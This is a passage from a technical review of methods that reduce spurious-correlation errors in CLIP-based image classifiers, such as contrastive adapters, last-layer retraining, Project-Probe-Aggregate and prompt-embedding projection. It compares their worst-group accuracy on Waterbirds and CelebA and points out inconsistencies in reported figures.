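| Neither (ordinary adapter) | 60.8 | 36.1 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| Guided sampling only | 56.3 | 84.5 | 58.7 | 58.5 |
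| Contrastive loss only | 75.2 | 51.4 | 67.4 | 66.9 |
| Both | 83.7 | 90.0 | 62.0 | 60.7 |

On CelebA, most of the improvement comes from guided sampling, which alone accounts for 48 of the 54 points. The contrastive loss adds 5.5. Even a linear probe gets 89.6% when Zhang and Ré balance its training data using the same inferred groups, a version of deep feature reweighting. The contrastive loss matters much more on Waterbirds, where guided sampling without it scores slightly below an ordinary adapter.

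On Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02, each ingredient lowers the score, and the ordinary adapter scores about eight points higher than the contrastive one. With ResNet-50, ordinary adapters had better worst-group accuracy on five of the seven image benchmarks that Zhang and Ré tested: these two, a second set of broad object classes, a second CIFAR mixture and a collection of satellite images. With ViT-L/14, even a plain linear probe beats the contrastive adapter on Living-17 (84.0% to 80.0%) and CIFAR-10.02 (87.5% to 82.2%). Zhang and Ré do find that contrastive adapters beat zero-shot classification on all nine of their benchmarks, two of which are text datasets. But contrastive adapters outperform ordinary training mainly where a spurious attribute predicts the class.

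Zhang and Ré also cut the Waterbirds training set to 100 images in the original proportions, which left one image in the smallest group. The contrastive adapter still beat zero-shot by 20.8 points. They report that Spread Spurious Attribute, a method that retrains a whole ResNet-50, finished 17.6 points below zero-shot and 42.6 points below the adapter. These figures do not quite agree, since the first two imply a gap of 38.4 points between the two methods.

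In either case, the comparison reflects the value of CLIP's pretraining as well as that of the method, because the adapter started from CLIP's embeddings and the competing method started from a network trained on ImageNet. The description also mentions cutting only the training data. If the Waterbirds validation set stayed whole, its 1,199 images with group labels outnumbered the training images by twelve to one.

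### Mixing the zero-shot classifier with the probe

WiSE-FT comes from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). It takes the weights $W_0$ of the zero-shot classifier and the weights $W_1$ of a trained one, and averages them:

$$W_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,W_0+\alpha\,W_1$$

For a linear classifier, this is the same as averaging the two sets of class scores. An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the zero-shot classifier and an $\alpha$ of 1 gives the probe. Zhang and Ré tried values of $\alpha$ in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

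On CelebA with ResNet-50, mixing the zero-shot classifier, which has a worst-group accuracy of 74.0%, with the probe, which has 11.9%, produces 85.6%. The two make opposite errors, so averaging them can correct both. Non-blond people make up 87% of the test images, so the zero-shot classifier's average accuracy of 81.9% means that it labelled roughly a fifth of them blond. The probe hardly ever labels a man blond.

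On Waterbirds, the zero-shot classifier and the linear probe both rely on the background, and mixing them does not help. The best mixture for ViT-L/14 is only as accurate as the probe alone, and the best for ResNet-50 appears to be the zero-shot classifier alone. WiSE-FT is still a strong baseline on CelebA, where it comes within five points of contrastive adapters on both models without clustering, anchors or a contrastive loss.

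### Is the information already in the embeddings?

Zhang and Ré conclude that CLIP's embeddings often already contain the information a classifier needs to classify every group accurately. An adapter takes only the embedding as input, so it cannot recover anything about the picture that the image encoder discarded. If it correctly classifies 83.7% of the birds in the worst group, the embeddings must distinguish most of those birds by class. Memorised training examples cannot explain this accuracy, because Zhang and Ré measured it on held-out test images.

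Later results support a stronger version of the claim, that even a linear classifier can extract the information from the embeddings. Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of training on ResNet-50, using groups inferred by their method, Project-Probe-Aggregate. A single linear layer reached 84.3% on Waterbirds and 91.1% on CelebA. A two-layer network reached 83.4% and 90.4%, and retraining CLIP's entire image encoder reached 83.7% and 91.8%. Retraining the encoder should have helped more if the embeddings were missing something important for these tasks.

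CLIP's embeddings contain the class information, but other features can dominate it. Zhang and Ré tested a classifier that gives each image the class of its nearest training image in CLIP's embedding space. Its accuracy on the worst group in CelebA was 19.4%. If that group is blond men, the nearest neighbour of a blond man is usually someone who isn't blond, probably another man. A trained classifier has to learn to give hair colour more weight than CLIP's embeddings do.

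Zhang and Ré acknowledge that the embeddings may lack the information needed for a task that differs greatly from the pretraining data. Chest X-rays seem to be such a case. You et al. tested methods on CheXpert, where the task is to tell whether an X-ray shows any illness and the groups combine that label with race and gender. Contrastive adapting reached 42.8% accuracy on the worst group with ResNet-50 and 49.6% with a larger model, no better than random guessing. Methods that used group labels in training reached at most about 68%.

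The use of group labels in validation weakens a different claim, that this information can be found without knowing the groups. Zhang and Ré used worst-group validation accuracy to choose the prompt template, learning rate, number of positives, stopping point and clustering procedure. These choices cannot add information to a frozen embedding, so the first claim still holds. But someone who did not suspect that gender matters could not have made them. Average accuracy would have favored the wrong model, since the CelebA probe that fails on blond men beats the contrastive adapter by four points on average. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) makes the same criticism of many methods in this field.

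How much these labels matter is disputed:

- *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) compares methods for training a ResNet-50 on CelebA. When the validation data had no group labels, many methods that infer groups did worse on the worst group than ordinary training.
- *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) reports that inferred subsets of the validation data can replace true groups for choosing a model.
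- *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) is less encouraging. On one dataset, validation scores were a shaky guide to test scores even with true labels. With automatically inferred labels, choosing by validation score was about as good as choosing at random.

None of these studies tests a contrastive adapter on CLIP. The closest evidence comes from *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025), which trains a small set of input vectors and, by its own account, uses no group labels for training or validation. It reports worst-group accuracy of 81.2% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA with ResNet-50, and 86.5% and 88.4% with ViT-L/14. These scores are close to the contrastive adapter's or better, so good worst-group accuracy on these two benchmarks may not require validation labels, but contrastive adapters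 themselves have not yet been tested without them.

### Reruns and later rankings

You et al. (2024) retrained contrastive adapters and got much lower scores for ResNet-50, with 69.9% on Waterbirds and 64.0% on CelebA, compared with 83.7% and 90.0% in the original results. For the larger model, they got 86.1% on Waterbirds and 76.1% on CelebA, compared with 86.9% and 84.6%.

This was not a close replication. They trained every method at the same learning rate, which was a hundredth of the one Zhang and Ré had selected, and used a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images. They also say that all their experiments, including the baselines, train only CLIP's final projection layer. If so, their "contrastive adapter" had no separate adapter network. The low scores show that contrastive adapting is sensitive to how it is trained, but don't settle whether the original CelebA result would hold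 up in a faithful rerun.

The same experiments partly confirm that ordinary training can hurt. On CelebA, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 70.6% to 23.3% for the larger model, but only from 65.8% to 52.8% for ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, it changed the score by less than four points. Zhu and colleagues also trained their own ordinary adapters, which transform the prompt embeddings as well as the image embeddings. Their ResNet-50 result on Waterbirds was 61.4%, close to Zhang and Ré's 60.8%, but their result on CelebA was 60.6%, compared with Zhang and Ré's 36.1%.

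Rankings from 2025 and 2026 mostly copy older scores. *SegDebias* (2025), which corrects CLIP at test time without training, repeats the 2022 scores for ordinary adapters. Zhu and colleagues list the original contrastive-adapter scores for Waterbirds and CelebA, but their scores for MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs taken indoors and outdoors, match those of You and colleagues. In Zhu and colleagues' table, contrastive adapters score 8.3 points below zero-shot on MetaShift with ResNet-50. In You and colleagues' own results, which include a matching zero-shot score, they score only 1.6 points below zero-shot with ResNet-50 and 2 points above it with the larger model.

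Among methods that train without group labels, Zhao and colleagues rank contrastive adapters seventh of eleven on Waterbirds and third on CelebA. Their table's row for contrastive adapters combines the ViT-L/14 score on Waterbirds, 86.9%, with the ResNet-50 score on CelebA, 90.0%, so no single model achieved both. Zhao and colleagues' own method reaches 90.8% on Waterbirds with ViT-B/16, which is smaller than ViT-L/14. Zhang and Ré had reported 83.1% for contrastive adapters with ViT-B/16, so the newer method's lead on matching models is nearly eight points, about twice the gap in the table. It achieves this by inserting trainable vectors inside the image encoder, which changes the embeddings themselves.

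## Last-layer retraining on CLIP features

If CLIP's embeddings already contain the information a classifier needs, fitting a new linear layer may be enough. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), which replaces only the final linear layer of a trained network and fits the new one on a small dataset with equal numbers of images from every group. On ordinary image networks, DFR matched the best methods of the time. On CLIP, its published worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 51.3% to 89.7%, depending on the model, the experimenters and whether they used known or inferred group labels.

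### Birds on a grey background

Kirichenko and colleagues first checked whether a network that relies on backgrounds has still learned what the birds look like. They trained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each on the usual images and on the same birds on a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Usual test images | Birds on grey |
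|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% (the standard set) | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. It failed on those groups, but did almost as well as the other networks when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class score for a full image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A new last layer can change how much each part contributes to that sum.

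All these networks started from ImageNet weights, and much of their knowledge of birds probably came from that pretraining. With networks trained from random weights, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 92.9% after ImageNet pretraining. On CelebA, which has far more training images, it reached 85.0% from random weights and 88.3% with pretraining. CelebA therefore provides better support than Waterbirds for the claim that ordinary training teaches a network the right features despite a shortcut. In one synthetic test, however, each image showed an easy digit above a harder photograph of a car or truck, and the digit always predicted the label. A new last layer could not distinguish cars from trucks with high accuracy.

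### Fitting the new layer

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network on all the training data in the usual way.
2. Take held-out images with group labels. Keep every image from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
3. Record the inputs to the last layer for these images, and scale each feature to mean zero and standard deviation one.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the class from those features.
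5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, and average the weights.

Write $h(x)$ for the features of image $x$, $w_c$ for the weights of class $c$, $W$ for all the weights together and $\hat D$ for the balanced set of $n$ images. Each fit minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in\hat D}-\log\frac{e^{w_y\cdot h(x)}}{\sum_c e^{w_c\cdot h(x)}}+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_1$$

The last term penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to zero. On Waterbirds, the balanced set has only about 500 images for 2,048 features, and removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7%. Worst-group accuracy was also lower when the balanced set came from the training images instead of held-out images (90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA), perhaps because the network already fits the training images too well.

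Images in the balanced set still show water and land, but the background no longer predicts the class, so giving it weight does little to improve the fit. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) slightly overstates this when it describes the set as a small dataset unaffected by spurious features.

The usual comparator is Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in the same paper as Waterbirds. It minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

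$$\min_\theta\max_g\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\theta;x,y)\mid g\right]$$

During training, Group DRO gives more weight to whichever groups currently have the highest loss. It needs group labels for every training image, while DFR needs them only for the held-out set. Kirichenko and colleagues report 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA for Group DRO, 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR, and 74.9% and 46.9% for ordinary training.

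Their closest parallel to frozen CLIP is an experiment on an ImageNet network whose features were not trained further on birds or faces. Training only a new last layer gave 88.7% on Waterbirds but 73.1% on CelebA. ImageNet has dozens of bird categories and none for hair colour, which may explain the difference.

### Guessed groups and true groups on CLIP

Zhang and Ré ran DFR on frozen CLIP embeddings without group labels for training. As with contrastive adapters, they guessed the groups from which predictions were right and which were wrong. For Waterbirds and CelebA, those predictions were based on clustering. To balance the groups, they either discarded images from the larger ones (subsampling) or upsampled the smaller ones.

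The last row of the table comes from You et al., who ran DFR on CLIP with true group labels. All figures are worst-group accuracy.

| | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 7.9% | 11.9% | 65.9% | 28.3% |
| DFR, guessed groups, subsampled | 63.9% | 76.9% | 51.9% | 76.3% |
| DFR, guessed groups, upsampled | 51.3% | 89.6% | 65.9% | 83.7% |
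| DFR, true groups | 73.2% | 82.2% | 89.7% | 85.6% |

For ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, guessed groups brought no benefit at all. Upsampling tied with the ordinary probe, and subsampling scored 14 points below it.

The differences between the true-group scores and the better guessed scores reflect the training setup as well as the labels, because You et al. used the same setup as in their rerun of contrastive adapters, which differed from Zhang and Ré's. The true-group score is higher by 9.3 points for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and by 23.8 for ViT-L/14. For ResNet-50 on CelebA, however, it is 7.4 points lower, and it is hard to believe that wrong labels improved the score.

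### Project-Probe-Aggregate, step by step

Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), the method of Zhu and colleagues, also fits linear layers to frozen CLIP embeddings, but it guesses the groups in a different way. It starts by training a classifier that is meant to fail on the rare groups. Let $x$ now stand for an image embedding, and let $Z$ be the matrix whose rows are the embeddings of the class prompts. The projection

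$$\Pi=I-Z^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Z$$

removes from $x$ everything that lies along the class prompts. With two classes, this takes away two of the 1,024 dimensions of a ResNet-50 embedding. Zhu and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the class from what is left, $\Pi x$, with a correction for unequal class sizes so that it does not answer "landbird" merely because most of the birds are landbirds. Within each class, the images that it gets wrong form one inferred group and the rest form another.

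The next step goes back to the full embedding and trains a linear probe to predict the inferred group instead of the class. If $h_g(x)=w_g\cdot x$ is the score for group $g$ and $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the training images, the loss for an image in group $g$ is

$$\ell(x,g)=-\ln\frac{e^{h_g(x)+\tau\ln\beta_g}}{\sum_{g'}e^{h_{g'}(x)+\tau\ln\beta_{g'}}}$$

During training, the $\ln\beta$ terms raise the scores of common groups relative to rare ones. With the true Waterbirds groups and $\tau=1$, the score for landbirds on land would start $\ln(3498/56)$, or about 4.1, above the score for waterbirds on land. The weights have to overcome this gap to classify the rare images correctly. The terms are dropped at test time, which removes the rare group's disadvantage.

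Finally, PPA adds up the weights of all the groups in each class, $w_y=\sum_{g\in\mathcal G(y)}w_g$, where $\mathcal G(y)$ is the set of groups in class $y$. This gives an ordinary linear classifier with one set of weights per class. To see why addition helps, suppose that each group's score is a term $u_y$ for the bird plus a term $v_s$ for the background. The total for class $y$ is then

$$\sum_s(u_y+v_s)=2u_y+v_{\text{water}}+v_{\text{land}}$$

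Both classes have the same two background terms, so these cancel and only the bird decides.

Zhu and colleagues claim to prove that this classifier minimizes the average error over equally weighted groups, but the last step of their proof is mistaken. The optimal rule adds the exponentials of each class's group scores. They replace this with the sum of the scores, which can rank the classes differently. If one class has group scores of 5 and −5 and the other has 1 and 1, the optimal rule chooses the first class and PPA chooses the second. The two rules agree when each score is the sum of a bird term and a background term. That is a reasonable assumption for Waterbirds, where Sagawa and colleagues pasted birds onto separate photographs, but less obviously so for hair and gender in real portraits.

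### Why removing the class helps find the groups

Zhu and colleagues explain the projection with a linear regression. Let $\gamma$ be the weight of the spurious feature when the regression has all the features, and $\gamma'$ its weight after the projection. Then

$$\gamma'=\gamma+\frac{r_s\cdot r_o}{r_s\cdot r_s}$$

Here $r_o$ is what the removed features contributed to the prediction and $r_s$ is the spurious feature, both after subtracting whatever the remaining features can explain. If the two are positively correlated, the spurious feature gains weight. This is omitted-variable bias, in which a regression leaves out a cause and a variable correlated with that cause absorbs part of its effect. The bias is usually unwanted, but PPA induces it deliberately, removing the evidence for "waterbird" so that a water background becomes the best remaining predictor.

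The argument assumes that the projection removes information about the bird and leaves information about the background intact. That cannot be quite right for CLIP, since Chuang and colleagues found that the bird prompts resemble prompts for land and water, but enough background information seems to survive for the method to work. On the Waterbirds training set with ResNet-50, the classifier's mistakes included 80.4% of the waterbirds on land, or 45 of the 56 images, and these made up 44.3% of its roughly 102 mistakes. Just Train Twice, which doesn't use the projection, found 44 of the 56 among about 183 mistakes. The projection therefore finds hardly any more of the rare images, but it picks out far fewer other images along with them.

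### How much true labels would add

Zhu and colleagues also trained the same linear layer on the same ResNet-50 embeddings with group labels from three sources. This comparison is much cleaner than the one between papers. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes of a classifier without the projection | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
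| Mistakes of a classifier with the projection | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| True group labels | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

Errors in PPA's own group labels lowered its score by 2.5 points on Waterbirds and by half a point or less on CelebA and MetaShift. Half a point is less than one image in the smallest test groups of those two benchmarks, which have 180 images in CelebA and 65 in MetaShift. Leaving out the projection made the group labels less accurate and lowered the CelebA score by 21 points. Without the correction for group size, PPA scored only 54.4% on Waterbirds and 29.4% on CelebA.

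Even with true labels, the classifier got 13.2% of the worst Waterbirds group wrong, so better group labels cannot remove those errors. Some may occur because only 56 training images show waterbirds on land, and the rest because a ResNet-50 embedding lacks the necessary information. A larger model should help with the latter. In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on CLIP embeddings to minimise worst-group loss with labelled data, and found that worst-group accuracy improved as the models and their pretraining data grew.

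PPA still uses group labels on validation images to choose $\tau$ and the stopping point. Fixing $\tau$ at 1 lowers the Waterbirds score from 84.3% to 82.7% and leaves CelebA unchanged. BAR is a better test of how PPA does without those labels. It contains photographs of six actions, such as climbing and fishing, and the usual location of each action is the spurious attribute. BAR has no validation set, so Zhu and colleagues kept the last version of the classifier. PPA beat both zero-shot classification and an ordinary probe, but by only about 2.5 points over the better of the two. With ResNet-50 it reached 76.8%, against 74.4% for zero-shot and 54.9% for the probe. With ViT-L/14 it reached 91.5%, against 81.7% and 89.0%.

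### Group DRO and the other methods

The next table compares the worst-group accuracy of PPA with that of four methods that You and colleagues trained on CLIP. One of the four is a fine-tuning method from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023). For this method, the table gives the better of two versions in each column.

| Method | Group labels in training | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
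|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | 75.1% | 84.1% | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| DFR | Yes | 73.2% | 82.2% | 89.7% | 85.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | 77.5% | 75.6% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| You and colleagues | No | 76.9% | 73.7% | 88.2% | 84.8% |
| PPA | No | 84.3% | 91.1% | 87.2% | 90.4% |

PPA beats Group DRO in three of the four columns despite having less information. This probably reflects the training more than the value of labels. Using true labels and one linear layer, Zhu and colleagues got 86.8% on Waterbirds with ResNet-50, nearly 12 points above the Group DRO score, so the model can do better than it did in the Group DRO run. PPA comes last on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, where the runs with true labels are strong.

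Zhu and colleagues copied most of these baselines with one change, listing DFR at 80.0% for ResNet-50 on CelebA instead of You and colleagues' 82.2%.

### Naming the spurious attribute in words

People who suspect a particular shortcut can often name it, even if they don't have time to label thousands of images. Yang and colleagues help users identify possible shortcuts first. An object detector lists what appears in the images, and their method ranks each object by how much CLIP's accuracy on a class drops when the object is absent. A person then decides which objects are spurious. For example, babies are a spurious clue for pacifiers, while yellow paint is arguably part of what makes a car a taxi.

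Yang and colleagues train only CLIP's projection layers, adding contrastive losses to CLIP's own. One loss separates images by class, and another separates them by group, so that waterbirds on water move away from waterbirds on land. A contrastive adapter does nearly the opposite, pulling those two groups together. The image version of the group loss needs a label for every image. A language version applies the same idea to text descriptions and needs only the attribute's name. On Waterbirds, they report worst-group accuracy 23 points above ordinary fine-tuning for ResNet-50 and 32 points above for a vision transformer. Reruns by You and colleagues show gains of at least 30 points on both models. Yang and colleagues say they left out CelebA because CLIP had not learned the dataset's link between gender and hair colour.

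Setlur and colleagues use the name more directly, in a method called Prompting for Robustness. CLIP predicts the spurious attribute of each training image from a text description, the predictions and the class labels together define the groups, and a new last layer minimises the worst-group loss as in Group DRO. This works because CLIP is much better at recognising backgrounds than birds. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 90.6% for the background and 59.4% for the bird. Telling the model in the prompt to ignore the background raised the second figure by only two points. On CelebA, the figures were 95.0% for the spurious attribute and 77.7% for the class. (Setlur and colleagues describe gender as the class and hair colour as the spurious attribute, but the scores look like those of the usual task, so this is probably a slip.)

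When one group is tiny, even accurate predictions can assign it many images that belong to another group. If CLIP recognised the background in 90% of the 56 images of waterbirds on land and 96% of the 1,057 images of waterbirds on water, the inferred "waterbird on land" group would contain about 50 images of waterbirds on land and 42 of waterbirds on water. Setlur and colleagues nevertheless report that their method performs nearly as well as Group DRO with human labels across five vision and language tasks.

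Setlur and colleagues also built a test from 2,400 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious attribute is a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it. They used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to label which X-rays show a drain. The worst-performing group is not the smallest, so they expect methods that balance groups by size, such as DFR, to do worse than Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with higher loss.

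### Calibration without a name or labels

You et al. assume that the spurious attribute is unknown. They first train CLIP's projection layer as usual and collect the images it misclassifies. Then they retrain the layer with a contrastive loss that pulls each of these images towards the centre of its class and away from images of other classes. They estimate the class centres from correctly classified images. They also apply a second, similar loss to the whole training set so that the layer does not overfit the few misclassified images. Removing this second loss lowered performance on Waterbirds by 7.3 points with ResNet-50 but only 1.2 with the vision transformer.

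This method does worse than PPA on CelebA, but You and colleagues also tested it on CheXpert, the chest X-ray benchmark on which contrastive adapters did no better than guessing. The method reached 54.4% with ResNet-50 and 64.1% with the vision transformer, while Group DRO with true labels reached 68.3% and 67.0%. Zhu and colleagues give no CheXpert score for PPA. They say it may perform poorly on X-rays because CLIP's text encoder may contain too little medical knowledge to provide useful class prompts.

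## Projecting a described spurious feature out of the text embeddings

The class prompt embeddings are the last layer of a zero-shot classifier, so changing them requires no images. Chuang and colleagues describe the spurious attribute in words, embed the descriptions with CLIP's text encoder, and project those directions out of the class prompt embeddings. This requires no training or labelled data. With ResNet-50, the full method raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 39.6% to 74.0%. The method uses the same kind of projection as Project-Probe-Aggregate, but removes the background instead of the class.

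### The orthogonal projection

For Waterbirds, Chuang and colleagues wrote eight prompts about backgrounds, including "This is a picture of a forest" and "This is a picture of an ocean". For CelebA they wrote six about gender, such as "A photo of a man". Let $A$ be the matrix whose columns are the embeddings of these prompts. The projection is

$$P_0=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

Multiplying a class embedding $z$ by $P_0$ subtracts the part of $z$ that is a linear combination of the columns of $A$. The factor $(A^{\top}A)^{-1}$ corrects for overlap between the columns. For example, prompts about a forest and a wood have similar embeddings, and without this factor the formula would subtract their shared part twice. $P_0z$ is orthogonal to the embeddings of all eight prompts, and the classifier compares image embeddings with it instead of with $z$.

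An invented example shows the effect using three coordinates, which stand for background (positive for water), bird type (positive for waterbirds) and what all bird pictures have in common.

- Text "waterbird": (0.6, 0.3, 0.74)
- Text "landbird": (−0.4, −0.3, 0.87)
- Image of a waterbird on land: (−0.6, 0.4, 0.69)

The image's score against the waterbird text is (−0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.3) + (0.69 × 0.74) = 0.27. Its score against the landbird text is 0.72, so the classifier predicts "landbird". The type of bird favours the right answer, but the background outweighs it. If the spurious prompts point exactly along the background coordinate, $P_0$ sets that coordinate to zero in both texts. The scores become 0.63 for waterbird and 0.48 for landbird, so the classifier correctly predicts "waterbird".

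### A tilted direction

Real prompts are unlikely to isolate the background so neatly, because a sentence about water may also suggest waterbirds. Suppose the estimated direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0), which mixes the background with the type of bird. Removing it turns the waterbird text into (0.07, −0.10, 0.74) and the landbird text into (0, 0, 0.87).

The projection removes almost all the background information from the text embeddings, but also almost all the information about the bird. On the bird coordinate, the waterbird text was 0.6 above the landbird text before the projection and is 0.10 below it afterward. The waterbird on land scores 0.43 for "waterbird" and 0.60 for "landbird", so it is misclassified again. A waterbird on water, which the unmodified classifier got right, is now misclassified too, with scores of 0.52 and 0.60.

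Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, raise the related objection that the embedding of a whole prompt contains more than the attribute, so projecting it out removes other content as well. For example, projecting out "a photo of a male doctor" would remove part of "doctor" along with "male". The problem is less severe for the prompts Chuang and colleagues used for classification, which name no bird or hair colour, but the projection still removes the general content those prompts share with any sentence about a picture. Lian and colleagues instead use differences between prompt embeddings, such as "male doctor" minus "female doctor", in which the shared content cancels.

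### Calibrating with pairs of prompts

Chuang and colleagues also use differences, but as a correction to $P_0$. They write pairs of prompts that describe the same class with different values of the spurious attribute, such as "This is a picture of a landbird with land background" and "This is a picture of a landbird with water background". After a good projection, the two should have nearly the same embedding. Let $S$ be the set of pairs and $z_i$, $z_j$ the embeddings in one pair. The calibrated matrix minimises

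$$\lVert P-P_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lVert Pz_i-Pz_j\rVert^2$$

The first term keeps $P$ close to the original projection, and the second penalises any difference that remains within a pair. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two.

No iterative training is necessary, because both terms are quadratic in $P$. Write $Z$ for the matrix whose columns are the differences $z_i-z_j$, and $\lambda'$ for $\lambda/|S|$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

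$$2(P-P_0)+2\lambda' PZZ^{\top}=0$$

and therefore

$$P^{*}=P_0\left(I+\lambda' ZZ^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

The inverse always exists, since $ZZ^{\top}$ has no negative eigenvalues.

The singular value decomposition $Z=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ makes the second factor easier to interpret. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions in embedding space, and each singular value $\sigma_k$ measures how much the pairs differ along direction $k$. In these terms,

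$$\left(I+\lambda' ZZ^{\top}\right)^{-1}=U\left(I+\lambda'\Sigma^2\right)^{-1}U^{\top}$$

This factor, the calibration matrix, multiplies the part of an embedding along direction $k$ by $1/(1+\lambda'\sigma_k^2)$. It shrinks directions in which the pairs differ a lot almost to nothing and leaves directions in which they agree unchanged. With $\lambda=1000$, which Chuang and colleagues use for classification, a direction loses half its strength if the average squared difference along it is 0.001, and about 99% if it is 0.1.

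Pairs can avoid the tilt in the example because both sentences name the same bird. The contribution of "waterbird" should roughly cancel in their difference, leaving mostly background. If one pair gives the difference (1, 0, 0), calibration shrinks the background coordinate of each text by a factor of 1,001 before the tilted projection acts on it. The table gives the scores for two images, with the waterbird score first.

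| Text embeddings | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.27 against 0.72 | 0.99 against 0.24 |
| Exact background direction removed | 0.63 against 0.48 | 0.63 against 0.48 |
| Tilted direction removed | 0.43 against 0.60 | 0.52 against 0.60 |
| Calibrated, then tilted direction removed | 0.67 against 0.44 | 0.50 against 0.61 |

(Rescaling the edited texts to length one would change the scores but none of the answers.)

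Calibration corrects the prediction for the waterbird on land, but the waterbird on water is still misclassified. The tilted projection comes last and puts some background back into the texts with the opposite sign, so the waterbird text is now slightly more similar to land backgrounds than to water backgrounds. Chuang and colleagues want each class text to be equally similar to both members of a pair, so that "doctor" is as close to "male doctor" as to "female doctor". They prove that the calibration matrix approximately achieves this when used alone, but multiplying by $P_0$ afterwards can undo it unless the two matrices happen to encode the same spurious directions.

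### Waterbirds and CelebA

All prompts are fixed in advance, so the method gives one result for each model and benchmark. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 39.6% (77.3%) | 75.9% (82.3%) | 45.3% (84.4%) | 72.8% (87.6%) |
| Projection only | 48.1% (83.6%) | 61.4% (86.4%), doubtful | 61.4% (86.4%), doubtful | 71.1% (87.0%) |
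| Calibrated projection | 74.0% (78.7%) | 82.2% (84.4%) | 68.8% (84.5%) | 76.1% (86.2%) |

The two results marked as doubtful are identical, including the gap of 25.0 points. A copying error is more likely than two different models producing the same figures on two different datasets by chance. Chuang and colleagues repeat the CelebA figures in a second table, so those are more likely to be correct. The figures are also arithmetically possible for CelebA, but only if the worst group is blond women. No whole number of the 180 blond men rounds to 61.4%, and a score that low on either non-blond group would pull the average below 86%. A loss of accuracy for blond women would make sense, because if the original classifier treated being a woman as a sign of blond hair, removing gender from the prompts took away a shortcut that had helped them.

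*PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) reports a different Waterbirds result for the same method on ViT-L/14, with 45.3% worst-group accuracy, 86.4% average accuracy and a gap of 41.1 points. But 45.3% is also the zero-shot score in the original paper, so *PRISM*'s figure could also be a mistake. The code page by Chuang and colleagues lists no results to check against. Neither doubtful figure is safe to use without rerunning the code.

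The calibrated results do not have this problem. On Waterbirds, the gains are far larger than sampling error. The CelebA gain with ViT-L/14 is much weaker evidence. Its three worst-group scores exactly match 131, 128 and 137 correct answers on the 180 photographs of blond men. If blond men were the worst group each time, calibration raised the number of correct answers from 131 by six, and projection alone lowered it by three.

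Chuang and colleagues emphasise that their gaps between average and worst-group accuracy are close to those of contrastive adapters. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, their gap is even smaller (4.7 points against 5.7), partly because their average accuracy is lower. The contrastive adapter's average and worst-group accuracy are both nearly ten points higher on that benchmark, but it needs thousands of labelled training images.

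### Which part does the work

Chuang and colleagues tested the two steps separately on ResNet-50. They also tried pairs without class names, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". All figures are worst-group accuracy.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 39.6% | 75.9% |
| Projection only | 48.1% | 61.4%, doubtful |
| Calibration only | 55.6% | 81.6% |
| Both | 74.0% | 82.2% |
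| Both, without class names in the pairs | 57.5% | 52.8% |

On CelebA, two pairs of prompts produce nearly all the gain, and the projection adds only 0.6 points. Chuang and colleagues suggest that gender is relatively easy to describe in a prompt. On Waterbirds, the two steps raise the score by 8.5 and 16.0 points separately but by 34.4 points together, so the list of backgrounds and the prompt pairs seem to capture different parts of the shortcut.

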